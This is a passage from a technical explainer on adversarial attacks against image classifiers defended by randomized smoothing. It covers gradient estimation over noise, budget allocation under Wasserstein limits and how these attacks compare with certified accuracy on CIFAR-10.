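Both steps increase their objectives. But most of the length of the step on the average of the losses goes toward making draw B, which is already misclassified, more wrong, and draw A is still classified correctly.

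### Does the choice matter in practice?

Salman and colleagues call the distinction crucial in practice, citing Cohen and colleagues' lack of success with the average of the losses. But many things could have weakened that attack, including its fixed steps of 0.1. Kumar and colleagues compared the objectives directly on single-draw classifiers for CIFAR-10, using the same number of steps and draws for each, and found the choice made very little difference.

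The weights may explain this. An attack usually starts from an image that the network classifies correctly on most draws, so q is close to 1 nearly everywhere and q(1 − q) is almost equal to 1 − q. The two directions separate only when the attack has succeeded on some draws but not others. Even then, they may stay close if the change that lowers q for one noisy copy also lowers it for the rest. In the example above, the directions differ about as much as they can because the two draws respond to different pixels.

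Kumar and colleagues' comparison covers one dataset and one type of defence, so its result may not hold for majority votes. Attacks on other randomised defences still tend to average the gradients of the losses, a method called "expectation over transformation" (EOT). *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) uses such an attack to test a defence that cleans pictures with an image-generating network before classifying them.

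### Estimating the gradient from a sample

Both objectives involve an average over all possible noise, which the attacker estimates with an average over m draws. Both estimates have random error. The estimate for the loss of the average is also biased, so averaging many such estimates would still not give the true value.

The bias comes from taking the logarithm of a sampled average. With one draw per step, the two objectives are identical, so an attacker who means to raise the loss of the average instead raises the average of the losses. Suppose q is 0.60 or 0.05 with equal probability. The loss of the average is then 1.12, and the average of the losses is 1.75. An estimate of the loss of the average from samples has an expected value of 1.75 with one draw, 1.44 with two, and within about 0.003 of the true value with 128. Salman and colleagues note that their gradient estimate is biased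 but found that it worked very well anyway.

Random error is the more serious problem at these sample sizes. It shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, m, so halving it takes four times as many draws. PGD rescales the gradient to a fixed length, so only the angle between the estimated direction and the true one matters. With thousands of pixel values, random errors are nearly at right angles to the true gradient. Suppose the error from one draw is ten times as long as the true gradient. The cosine of the angle, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one, is then about 0.10 with one draw, 0.27 with 8, 0.75 with 128 and 0.95 with 1,000.

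Cohen and colleagues drew 1,000 fresh noise samples at each of 20 steps. With this method the objective shifts a little at every step, but the errors partly cancel over the course of the attack. When Salman and colleagues generate attacks for use in training, they keep the same samples throughout each attack because they expect this to stabilise it. PGD then maximises a fixed objective, but it may find a change to the input that works on those samples and less well on new noise. An attacker who reuses samples therefore has to measure success on noise that wasn't used in the attack.

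Each draw also requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so using more draws takes more computation. Cohen and colleagues' attack needs 20,000 of these pairs of passes per picture. Kumar and colleagues use 128 draws at each of 20 steps, or 2,560 pairs, and repeat the attack at 16 magnitudes, for a total of 40,960 per picture. Testing 1,000 pictures, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, therefore takes them about 41 million pairs.

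### How many draws are enough?

Salman and colleagues tested their attack on Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers using 1 to 128 noise draws. With one draw, it did worse than ordinary PGD, which attacks the base classifier and ignores the noise. The attack grew stronger with more draws, but they saw no noticeable improvement beyond 128. Kumar and colleagues used 128 draws based on this work.

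In the same experiments, accuracy under attack rose when the defender used more copies in the majority vote, because the classifier abstained less often. Salman and colleagues found that using more draws to generate attacks during training tended to produce classifiers with higher certified accuracy, although they used at most 8 draws to limit the computation.

Recent tests on other random defences differ on where the benefit of more draws levels off. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) generates attacks on one defence and tries them on others. Going from 1 draw to 5 helped substantially, but going from 5 to 10 added little and took much longer. In *DRIFT* (2025), the benefit depended on how large a change the attacker could make. With a limit of 1/255 of the brightness range on each pixel, raising the number of draws from 10 to 20 lowered the defence's accuracy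 by 1.06 percentage points. With a limit of 8/255, the same increase lowered accuracy by 6.34 points, and going from 5 to 20 draws lowered it by about 19.

If the same pattern holds for Gaussian smoothing, an attack with too few draws would underestimate the damage most at large attack magnitudes. Salman and colleagues' finding that 128 draws suffice is reassuring, but it applies to majority votes. An attacker of a single-draw classifier can gain from increases in the error probability that are too small to change a majority vote.

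Averaging over more draws cannot remove every effect of randomness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) studies defences that add noise to a picture and then remove it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and reviews tests of one such defence, DiffPure, on CIFAR-10. DiffPure's developers reported an accuracy of 70.64% under attack. Later attacks that averaged full gradients over the noise reduced this to about 46%, and an attack with the randomness held fixed reduced it to 16.8%.

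Liu and Wei attribute the remaining gap to gradient masking, in which a defence withstands attack because the attacker's gradients are poor. They find that the size of the gap depends on the cosine between the direction the attacker uses and the best direction for the noise drawn. For the smoothing defences covered here, though, part of such a gap is real protection, because the guarantees assume an attacker who doesn't know the noise, and no single change can be best for every draw. An attack that uses the drawn noise measures the weakness of the base classifier on one noisy picture, which is different from the quantity bounded by Kumar and colleagues' certificate.

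### Attacking without the network's gradient

A formula known as Stein's lemma gives the gradient of the soft smoothed classifier without differentiating the network:

∇G_y(x) = average over z of (z/σ²) · F_y(x + z)

G_y(x) adds up the network's outputs over all noisy pictures, weighted by the density of the noise around x. Moving x shifts the density but doesn't change the network's output at each noisy picture, so the attacker can differentiate the density, which has a simple formula, rather than the network. In effect, the attacker averages the noise vectors, weighting each by the output it produced, and moves x in the opposite direction.

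The formula also holds when F_y is replaced by 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true success probability, without using softmax as a substitute. An attacker who can see only the classifier's answers could use it.

Salman and colleagues nevertheless found this attack quite weak, and suspect that its random error is too large. The number of pixel values in an image supports their suspicion. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. If the classifier gets the picture right half the time, the gradient of the success probability is at most about 0.4/σ long, but each correct draw contributes a vector about 55/σ long. Even if the gradient is that long, the attacker needs about 9,700 draws per step to reduce the random error to the same length. With 128 draws, the error is almost nine times as long as the gradient, and the cosine between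 the estimated and true directions is about 0.11.

Subtracting a constant from every output reduces the error. It doesn't change the expected result, because the noise vectors average to zero. In this example, subtracting one half cuts the number of draws needed to about 4,800. *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (2024) compares several ways to reduce the error for smoothed functions in general. Subtracting the function's value at the unperturbed point reduced the error, especially where that value was large. Pairing each draw with its mirror image generally did worse than the alternatives.

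An attacker without the network's gradient can also estimate it by querying the classifier at two nearby pictures and dividing the difference in output by the distance between them. Randomness makes this much harder. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) analyses a defence that switches at random between two models with similar outputs. The errors from switching cancel out on average, but switching can add an error to any single estimate equal to the difference between the models' outputs divided by the distance between the queries. If the outputs differ by 0.05 and the pictures are 0.001 apart, the error is 50. Single-draw smoothing is worse for such an attacker, since two queries on the same picture can return different classes.

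### The same gradient applied to training data

Kumar and colleagues also used the average of the losses to make "unlearnable" data, which are pictures altered so that a model trained on them does badly on clean ones. They changed each picture to lower the loss, so that the model would learn from the alterations instead of the content. They first trained a stand-in model on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, then altered another 20,000 for training and 10,000 for validation, keeping the ℓ2 length of each change to at most ε. Against smoothing, they estimated the gradient from 8 noise draws, held fixed over 20 steps of length 0.1ε. Models without smoothing scored well on the altered validation pictures and badly on clean test pictures, as intended. With smoothing, the two accuracies were similar even for large changes, though smoothing substantially reduced overall accuracy. Eight draws is few compared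 with Salman and colleagues' tests, so a stronger attack might open a wider gap. But however the gradient is computed, the certificate guarantees that accuracy on clean pictures is at most ψ(ε) below accuracy on altered ones, because the average change is at most ε.

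## How large a perturbation should each input receive?

Under a dataset budget, an attacker who has found a harmful direction for each picture must still decide how far to move it. This is simplest for an undefended network, which always classifies the same picture the same way. Each picture then has a smallest change that makes the network misclassify it, and moving the picture less or more than that wastes budget.

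### Undefended networks

Each flipped image adds the same amount, 1/n, to the error rate, so the attacker should start with the images that need the smallest perturbations. If an attack flips one image and leaves alone another that needs a smaller perturbation, swapping the two gives the same number of errors with a smaller total perturbation. Therefore, no other selection with the same total can produce more errors.

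Kumar and colleagues estimate the shortest change with an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which minimises

‖δ‖₂² + k · (the true class's lead over its closest rival, or 0 if it has none)

The weight k must be large enough for the change to make the network misclassify the input, but too large a k may make the change larger than necessary. The attack therefore tries several values of k and keeps the smallest change that works.

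The attacker then sets a cut-off D, uses every change shorter than D and leaves the other pictures alone. In the four-picture example from earlier, the network already misclassified one picture, and the others needed changes of 0.4, 0.9 and 3.0. Raising the cut-off gives these results:

| Cut-off D | Average change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.325 | 25% |
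| 4 | 1.075 | 0% |

Sweeping D in this way on a real dataset traces a curve of accuracy against average change. The Carlini–Wagner attack can miss the shortest change, so a better search could lower this curve.

The curve's horizontal axis needs some care, because the average change over a set of test pictures only estimates the average over the whole distribution. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, the published version of the same work, add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values between 0 and B, the true average exceeds the measured one by more than

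B · √(ln(100) / (2n))

with a probability of at most 1%. With 10,000 pictures and a cut-off of 1, the margin is 0.015.

They also test an attacker who needs no such estimate. If the shortest change has length d and the budget is ε, this attacker always uses the change when d ≤ ε, and otherwise uses it with probability ε/d. The expected change is at most ε for every picture, so the average is too. But this attacker also uses budget on pictures that need large changes. In the four-picture example with ε = 0.5, it makes an average change of 0.35 and leaves an expected accuracy of 32%, while the cut-off attacker reduces accuracy to 25% with an average change of 0.325.

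### Why a cut-off fails under single-draw smoothing

Suppose a change of length 0.1 is enough to fool the base classifier on a clean picture. Under single-draw smoothing with σ = 0.5, the base classifier receives the altered picture only after noise of length about 28 has been added. The change can then raise the probability of an error by at most ψ(0.1), or 8 percentage points, so the length found by the Carlini–Wagner attack is no longer the length at which an attack succeeds.

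Even a larger perturbation cannot guarantee an error, because Gaussian noise can move an image anywhere in pixel space, including regions where the base classifier returns the true class. Kumar and colleagues therefore replace the single perturbation length with a success probability at each attack magnitude. For each image, the attacker needs a gain curve, which gives the rise in misclassification probability as a function of the magnitude e.

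### The shape of a gain curve

For the flat-boundary classifier, the gain is the worst-case loss derived earlier for a picture with clean success probability p:

gain(e) = p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − e/σ)

Its slope is

φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − e/σ) / σ

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For p above one half, the slope starts small, rises until e = σΦ⁻¹(p) and then falls, which makes the curve S-shaped. It is steepest exactly at Cohen and colleagues' certified radius, where the altered picture lies on the boundary. For p at or below one half, the clean picture is already on the boundary or beyond it, so the curve only flattens.

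The following table gives the gain for σ = 0.5, with the gain per unit of magnitude in brackets:

| Magnitude e | p = 0.99 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.024 (0.10) | 0.117 (0.47) | 0.191 (0.77) |
| 0.5 | 0.082 (0.16) | 0.289 (0.58) | 0.341 (0.68) |
| 1.0 | 0.362 (0.36) | 0.664 (0.66) | 0.477 (0.48) |
| 1.5 | 0.740 (0.49) | 0.857 (0.57) | 0.499 (0.33) |
| 2.0 | 0.943 (0.47) | 0.897 (0.45) | 0.500 (0.25) |

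If the classifier gets a picture right half the time, the attacker's gain per unit of change is highest when the change is very small. If it gets the picture right 99% of the time, a very small change gains almost nothing, and the gain per unit peaks at about 0.50 when e is 1.67. This is why the attacker in the earlier example changed 30% of such pictures by 1.67 each and left the rest alone.

As σ shrinks, the S-curve steepens toward a jump at the distance to the boundary, which is the situation on an undefended network.

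A real network's gain curve can have a different shape, but it can't rise above this worst case. Salman and colleagues show that, for any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of the success probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, which also limits the curve's slope at each point. With σ = 0.5, the success probability can fall at a rate of at most 0.05 per unit of distance when it is 0.99, 0.35 when it is 0.9 and 0.80 when it is 0.5. Within these limits, a network's gain curve may level off and then rise again.

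The attacker cannot observe the true gain curve, because PGD finds one altered picture at each magnitude and a better search might find a more damaging one. The true curve never falls as e grows, since a larger ball contains every smaller one, but a measured curve can fall if PGD finds a less damaging picture at a larger magnitude.

### The threshold attack, step by step

Kumar and colleagues choose a magnitude for each picture as follows:

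1. Run PGD separately at 16 magnitudes, e = 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 2. Each run takes 20 steps of length e/10 and averages the gradient over 128 noise draws.
2. Use 100 noise draws to estimate the misclassification probability of the clean picture and of each altered version. The difference between the two is the estimated gain.
3. Divide each gain by its magnitude e.
4. Choose the largest e for which this ratio exceeds a threshold γ. If no magnitude qualifies, leave the picture unchanged.
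5. Estimate the accuracy on the chosen version with 100 new noise draws.

Averaging the chosen magnitudes and the accuracies over all pictures gives one point on a plot of accuracy against distance. Repeating the last two steps for other values of γ gives the rest of the curve.

The PGD runs do not depend on γ, so the attacker needs to do them only once. They account for nearly all the computation, taking 40,960 forward and backward passes per picture, compared with 1,700 forward passes for estimating the gains.

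Kumar and colleagues also use γ for the cut-off on undefended networks, but raising that cut-off lets the attacker change more pictures, while raising the threshold makes the attacker more selective. Since a gain cannot exceed 1, a magnitude can qualify under a threshold of γ only if it is below 1/γ.

Suppose PGD at three magnitudes gives these estimated gains for one picture:

| Magnitude e | Gain | Gain per unit |
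|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

With γ = 0.65, no magnitude qualifies, so the attacker leaves the picture unchanged. With γ = 0.58, only 0.5 qualifies. With γ = 0.5, both 0.5 and 1 qualify, and the attacker uses the larger. With γ = 0.3, all three qualify, and the attacker uses 2.

Increasing the magnitude from 1 to 2 in that last case doubles the distance but adds a gain of only 0.15, half of what the threshold requires. Magnitude 2 still qualifies because the ratio averages the gain over the whole distance. Better allocation rules can avoid this weakness.

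Taking the largest qualifying magnitude does have an advantage on S-shaped curves. With γ = 0.45, the picture with p = 0.99 in the earlier table fails the test at magnitudes 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 but passes at 1.5 and 2.0. An attacker who tried magnitudes in increasing order and stopped at the first failure would never attack that picture.

To see how a sweep over γ works, take a dataset of three pictures with success probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.50, each with the flat-boundary gain curve for σ = 0.5. With exact gains and the same 16 magnitudes, the attack does the following:

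| γ | e for p = 0.99 | e for p = 0.90 | e for p = 0.50 | Average e | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 70.6% |
| 0.60 | 0 | 1.375 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 38.9% |
| 0.45 | 2 | 1.875 | 1 | 1.625 | 2.6% |

At γ = 0.80 the attacker changes nothing, because no gain curve can rise faster than about 0.4/σ per unit, which is 0.80 here. As γ falls, the attacker first changes the picture on the boundary, then the one the classifier gets right fairly reliably, and finally the one it almost always gets right.

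### Sampling error at small magnitudes

With 100 noise draws, the estimated gains are rough, and dividing by a small e magnifies the error. Suppose the classifier gets a picture wrong 10% of the time and no attack changes that. If the attacker measures the clean and altered error rates on separate sets of 100 draws, the estimated gain has a standard deviation of 0.042 around its true value of zero. The estimated gain per unit has a standard deviation of 0.34 at e = 1/8, the smallest magnitude, and 0.02 at e = 2. For σ = 0.5 the true gain per unit cannot exceed 0.80, so the estimate at e = 1/8 is nearly useless for a single picture. Making it as precise as the estimate at e = 2 would take 256 times as many draws.

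With γ = 0.5, an attack at e = 1/8 qualifies if the altered picture produces seven more errors than the clean one. For the picture just described, this happens by chance about 6% of the time. At e = 1 the attack needs 51 more errors, which practically never happens by chance. Using the same noise draws for both pictures would reduce the problem, because much of the sampling error would cancel out.

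These lucky results are the reason for drawing new noise before scoring the attack. Every picture that qualifies by luck at e = 1/8 shows at least seven extra errors on the draws the attacker used to choose it, so scoring it on the same draws would credit the attack with at least seven percentage points of damage on that picture when the true damage is zero. On a large enough scale, this selection bias could make an attack appear to break a valid certificate.

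New draws correct the score but don't change the magnitude already chosen. The attacker still spends 1/8 on a picture for no gain, and a lucky result at a large magnitude can displace a better choice at a smaller one. Sampling error therefore makes the attack weaker than it would be with exact gains.

Kumar and colleagues keep the scoring noise fixed while they vary γ, which prevents fresh noise from adding bumps to the curve. But neighbouring points then share the same errors, so the curve can be smooth without being precise. With 1,000 pictures and 100 draws each, the noise adds a standard error of at most 0.16 percentage points to the accuracy. The choice of pictures adds a larger standard error, of up to 1.6 points.

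### Why the reported distance is too large

PGD at magnitude e may change an input by less than e, but Kumar and colleagues still count the change as e when they compute the average distance. This average is at least the true average change, which is at least the Wasserstein distance. Every plotted attack therefore stays within the budget shown, though a smaller budget may have been enough for the same damage.

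The overstatement is probably small when PGD works well, and it is largest when PGD works badly. Twenty steps of length e/10 add up to 2e, so steps in roughly the same direction move the picture to the edge of the ball. If the gradient estimates were pure noise, the steps would be almost at right angles to one another, and the total change would be only about 0.45e.

The 2023 version adds a Hoeffding margin here as well, based on every chosen magnitude being at most 2 and at most 1/γ. For 1,000 pictures, the margin is 0.096 when γ is 0.5 or less, and 0.048 when γ is 1. An attack with γ = 0.5 and an average magnitude of 0.25 is therefore plotted at about 0.35. The margin protects against an unrepresentative sample of pictures but makes the attack look less efficient.

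### Results on CIFAR-10

Kumar and colleagues attack ResNet-110 classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, and smooth each one with the same level of noise as in its training. Cohen and colleagues trained such networks at four noise levels, and their majority-vote accuracies on clean pictures show the cost of more noise:

| σ | Majority-vote accuracy | ψ(0.25) |
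|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 70 points |
| 0.25 | 77% | 38 points |
| 0.50 | 66% | 20 points |
| 1.00 | 47% | 10 points |

The last column gives the largest possible loss of single-draw accuracy under an average budget of 0.25. If single-draw accuracy equalled majority-vote accuracy, the certified accuracies would be about 13%, 39%, 46% and 37%. These figures are rough because the two accuracies generally differ, but they show why neither the most accurate classifier nor the noisiest one necessarily has the best guarantee.

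Kumar and colleagues plot the undefended network's accuracy under the cut-off attack and report that the smoothed classifiers' certified accuracy is much higher. The comparison favours the undefended network, since a better attack could only lower its accuracy, while no attack within the budget can push a smoothed classifier's accuracy below its certified value, apart from a small chance of error in estimating clean accuracy. If smoothing has reduced clean accuracy, the smoothed classifiers can't keep their advantage all the way down to a budget of zero.

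They then run the threshold attack on the smoothed classifiers, using a tenth of the test set. Comparing the undefended network's accuracy with the resulting accuracy is less conclusive than comparing it with the certificate, because the attack has to estimate gradients and gains from noisy samples. Some of the smoothed classifiers' apparent advantage could therefore come from a weaker attack.

The 2023 version repeats the experiments with a smaller network, ResNet-20, on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits from street photographs. Kumar and colleagues report similar trends for the certificates on both datasets.

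The range of magnitudes is another reason the attack may understate the possible damage. Kumar and colleagues use the same 16 magnitudes at every noise level, but the flat-boundary gain curve depends on e/σ, so it stretches over a wider range of magnitudes as σ grows. At σ = 0.12, neighbouring magnitudes are slightly more than one standard deviation apart. In the worst case, a picture with p = 0.90 then falls to success probabilities of 0.59, 0.21 and 0.03 at the first three magnitudes, so the attacker has little choice between a weak attack and a nearly complete one.

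At σ = 1, the largest magnitude, e = 2, is too small for the most reliable pictures. For a picture with p = 0.99, it lowers the success probability by at most 0.36, or 0.18 per unit. A change of 3.3 could lower it by about 0.83, or 0.25 per unit. With γ = 0.2, the threshold attack would not perturb this picture, even though a larger change would qualify. Adding larger magnitudes would fix this, but each would require another 2,560 forward and backward passes per picture.

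## Is there a better way to spend an average budget?

Kumar and colleagues' threshold rule uses only a picture's average gain per unit of magnitude. An attacker can use the same measurements to calculate how much each extra unit adds, and so cause more errors with the same budget.

### The allocation problem

Let gᵢ be the gain curve of picture i. The attacker chooses a magnitude eᵢ for each of n pictures in order to

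maximise (1/n) Σ gᵢ(eᵢ), subject to (1/n) Σ eᵢ ≤ ε

The pictures affect one another only through the shared budget, so the attacker can separate them by putting a price λ on each unit of magnitude. For each picture on its own, the attacker then picks

the magnitude e that maximises gᵢ(e) − λe

This is the Lagrangian rule, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier. If the chosen magnitudes average exactly ε, no other choice within the budget has a larger total gain. Any such choice would also have a larger total of gain minus λ times magnitude, which the rule already maximizes for every picture. The attacker raises λ if the average magnitude exceeds ε and lowers it if the average is below ε.

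Here is the earlier picture with three magnitudes, at a price of 0.3:

| Magnitude e | Gain | Gain per unit | Extra gain per extra unit | Gain − 0.3e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

With γ = 0.3, the threshold rule picks 2, because 0.35 exceeds 0.3. With λ = 0.3, the Lagrangian rule picks 1, because going from 1 to 2 gains 0.15, which is less than the added penalty of 0.30.

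When γ = λ, the two rules attack the same images, because the gain from a magnitude exceeds λ times that magnitude exactly when the gain per unit exceeds λ. But the threshold rule never uses a smaller magnitude than the Lagrangian rule, and often uses a larger one.

The two rules can be compared fairly only at equal budgets. We now add a second picture to the example, with gains of 0.14, 0.28 and 0.35 at the same three magnitudes. With γ = 0.3, the threshold rule moves the first picture by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, for a total distance of 2 and a total gain of 0.70. With λ = 0.25, the Lagrangian rule moves both pictures by 1, for the same total distance but a total gain of 0.83.

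### Splitting a picture's mass

As λ falls, the magnitude chosen by the Lagrangian rule can jump to a much larger value, so there may be no λ that uses up the budget exactly. The attacker can use the remaining budget by splitting a picture's mass, altering the picture only some of the times it comes up, as with the fourth picture in the four-picture example.

Suppose an attacker gains 0.02 by moving a picture by 0.25, and 0.36 by moving it by 1. Moving it by 1 a quarter of the time also uses a budget of 0.25 on average, but the average gain is 0.09. The attacker can reach any point on the straight line between two points of the gain curve by mixing their magnitudes. The best mixtures trace the concave envelope, which is the lowest curve that lies on or above the gain curve and never bends upward. The envelope replaces the slow start of an S-shaped curve with a straight line.

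*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* shows that, for a fixed list of candidate versions of N data points, some best plan uses at most N + 1 versions in total, so it splits at most one data point. With 1,000 test pictures, not splitting that point reduces the attack's damage by at most 0.1 percentage points.

For the earlier dataset with success probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.50, the threshold attack with γ = 0.60 used an average magnitude of 0.667 and left an accuracy of 38.9%. The best plan with the same average leaves 37.6%. It moves the 0.90 and 0.50 pictures slightly less than the threshold attack did, by 1.12 and 0.48, and uses the rest of the budget to move the 0.99 picture by 1.65 about 24% of the time. The improvement is small here because the threshold rule's choices were already close to the best ones. Kumar and colleagues tested only the threshold rule, so the size of the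 improvement on their CIFAR-10 classifiers is unknown.

### Even spending against concentrated spending

The difference is larger for a dataset of identical pictures. Suppose the classifier gets each picture right with probability 0.9, σ is 0.5, the budget is 0.25, and the base classifier has a flat boundary. Moving every picture by 0.25 lowers that probability to 0.783, so accuracy falls by 11.7 percentage points.

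The attacker gains most per unit of budget by moving these pictures a distance of about 0.95, which lowers the probability of correct classification to 0.268. The budget is enough to move about 26% of the pictures that far. The other 74% keep their probability of 0.9, and overall accuracy falls to 73.4%, a loss of 16.6 points. This loss is over 40% larger than if the attacker had spread the budget evenly, using the same direction for each picture.

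The advantage shrinks as the budget grows:

| Budget ε | Loss if spread evenly | Loss if concentrated | General limit ψ(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.0 points | 6.7 points | 8.0 points |
| 0.25 | 11.7 | 16.6 | 19.7 |
| 0.50 | 28.9 | 33.3 | 38.3 |
| 0.95 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 65.8 |

Once the budget reaches about 0.95, the attacker can move every picture past the slow part of its curve, and spreading the budget evenly is best.

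No attack can take more than 16.6 points from this dataset at ε = 0.25. For any price λ, the attacker's damage satisfies

loss of accuracy ≤ λε + average over pictures of the largest value of gᵢ(e) − λe

since the attacker spends at most ε on average and no picture can yield more than its largest surplus over the price. At λ = 0.665 the surplus here is zero, so the bound is 0.665 × 0.25, or 16.6 points. The flat-boundary curve is the worst case for any base classifier with that clean success probability, which makes this a valid limit for every network, and a tighter one than ψ(ε). A defender who wanted to use it on real data would have to know how the success probabilities are distributed across pictures, whereas ψ(ε) needs only σ and the budget.

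### The knapsack behind undefended networks

For a network without noise, each gain curve is a single step from 0 to 1 at the distance d to the nearest misclassified input. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020) show in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* that the worst error rate under an average budget is the solution to a fractional knapsack problem, where items are chosen to fit a limited capacity and part of an item may be taken. The best plan, like the cut-off attack, starts with the pictures that have the smallest d, but it can also move only part of the last picture's probability mass.

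In the four-picture example with a budget of 0.5, the cut-off attack achieves an error rate of 75%. Flipping the last picture 23% of the time raises that to 80.8%.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright also use an equivalent formula, derived earlier by Blanchet and Murthy:

worst error rate = smallest value over t > 0 of tε + average of max(0, 1 − td)

The number t has the same role as λ. Flipping a picture at distance d adds 1 and subtracts td, so it gives a net gain only if d is below 1/t. In the example, the smallest value occurs at t = 1/3, where flipping the picture at distance 3.0 gives a net gain of zero.

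A defender can also use the formula to see which distances matter. If the budget is too small to finish flipping even the nearest picture, the error rate rises by ε divided by that picture's distance. With ε = 0.05 in the example, it rises by 0.05/0.4, or 12.5 percentage points, however far away the other pictures are. For larger budgets, Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the best classifier maximises the average distance of its most vulnerable pictures, where the share counted as vulnerable equals the worst-case error rate.

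Allocating the budget is easy once the distances are known, but finding those distances for a neural network is hard. Most later work on average budgets is about how to search for them.

### Letting the gradient set the magnitude

Bai and colleagues avoid computing distances. Their attack, W-PGD, changes the whole test set at once and uses the length of each picture's gradient to decide how far to move it. For a Wasserstein distance of order p (again an exponent, not a probability), a single step moves each picture along its gradient by

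δ · (‖∇L‖ / Υ)^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

δ is the budget and ‖∇L‖ is the length of that picture's loss gradient. Υ is an average of those lengths over the dataset, which scales the step to use exactly the budget. The full attack takes many smaller steps. After each one, it measures the total distance moved and, if it exceeds the budget, shrinks every picture's change by the same factor. In principle, computing this distance requires an optimal transport solver, but Bai and colleagues pair each picture with its own altered version, which can overstate the distance but not understate it.

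The order p decides how unequal the magnitudes are. Take two pictures whose gradients have lengths 1 and 3, and a budget of 0.5:

| Order p | Change to the flatter picture | Change to the steeper picture | Predicted rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.12 |
| 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| approaching 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The method reduces to ordinary PGD with the same perturbation limit for every image when p = ∞, and it puts the whole budget on the image where the loss is steepest when p is close to 1.

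Bai and colleagues' theorem requires p above 1, but the certificate for single-draw smoothing uses p = 1. The difference matters even for tiny budgets. For the identical pictures above, the gradient at the clean picture predicts a gain of 0.35 per unit of budget, but an attacker who moves a few pictures a long way gains 0.665. This advantage remains under W₁ however small the budget, but disappears under W₂ as the budget shrinks, because W₂ counts the square of each distance moved.

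If the limit of 0.25 applied to W₂, the best plan would be to move every identical picture by 0.25. Moving 26% of them by 0.95 gives a root-mean-square distance of 0.49, nearly twice the limit. The Lagrangian rule also covers this case, with a penalty of λeᵖ instead of λe.

A similar change happens on an undefended network. With a W₂ budget of 0.5, the attacker in the four-picture example still flips the pictures at 0.4 and 0.9, but can flip the one at 3.0 only 0.3% of the time, compared with 23% under W₁.

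W-PGD at p = 2 satisfies a W₁ budget of the same size, since an average never exceeds a root mean square. But against a smoothed classifier, its starting point would be a weakness. Identical pictures have identical gradients, so with exact gradients it would spread the budget evenly and never find the concentrated plan. It would also give reliable pictures little of the budget at first. On the flat-boundary curve with σ = 0.5, the success probability of a picture at 0.50 initially falls 15 times as fast as that of a picture at 0.99. Yet a large move on the reliable picture can lower success probability more per unit of budget than moving the less reliable picture further.

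### Budget wasted on pictures that are already wrong

The choice of loss made little difference in Kumar and colleagues' attacks that used a separate run for each magnitude, but it makes a large difference when gradients also determine how the budget is divided. Cross-entropy keeps rising as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so W-PGD with this loss keeps using budget to change pictures that are already misclassified.

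Bai and colleagues therefore start from a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified picture it is

−(true class's score − second-highest score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

and it rises to zero as the true class loses its lead. Their rectified version, ReDLR, stays at zero for misclassified pictures, so those pictures have no gradient and attract no further budget.

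They attacked networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks, on CIFAR-10. These are their average accuracies when the measure of change is the largest change to any pixel value, with a limit of 8/255 of the brightness range:

| Attack | Limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks | Every picture | 57.66% |
| W-PGD with cross-entropy | W₂ | 61.32% |
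| W-PGD with DLR | W₂ | 79.00% |
| W-PGD with ReDLR | W₂ | 45.46% |

Since W₂ is the looser limit, the best possible W₂ attack must reduce accuracy to 57.66% or lower. Attacks using the two ordinary losses did not exploit the looser limit. With ℓ2 distance and a limit of 0.5, ReDLR again did best, reducing accuracy to 61.69%, compared with 74.62% for cross-entropy.

Under single-draw smoothing, the network rarely misclassifies a picture on every noise draw, so switching off whole pictures would not help much. An attacker could instead apply ReDLR to each noisy copy. This would stop copies that the network already misclassifies from influencing the direction, which they still do when the attacker averages the losses.

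### Separating magnitude from direction

He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, adapt W-PGD to networks that choose trades to offset the risk of a financial contract. The attacker alters simulated price histories, again within a budget shared across all of them. In a variant called WBPGD, they write each altered history as

original + budget × direction

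and update the two factors separately. A single step gives the same result as W-PGD. Over many steps, the attack can change how much budget a history receives without also changing its direction.

The separation helps mainly at large budgets. The hedging loss was 1.928 without an attack, and W-PGD and WBPGD both raised it to 1.964 with a budget of 0.01. With a budget of 0.5, W-PGD raised it to 7.54 and WBPGD to 8.07.

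Neither method finds the best attack reliably. He et al. also let the attacker alter a second series, the price's variance, under a combined budget. The attacker can still leave the variance alone and make any price change that was allowed before, so the best attack on both series must be at least as harmful as the best attack on the price alone. But WBPGD reached only 7.74 on both series, compared with 8.07 on the price alone.

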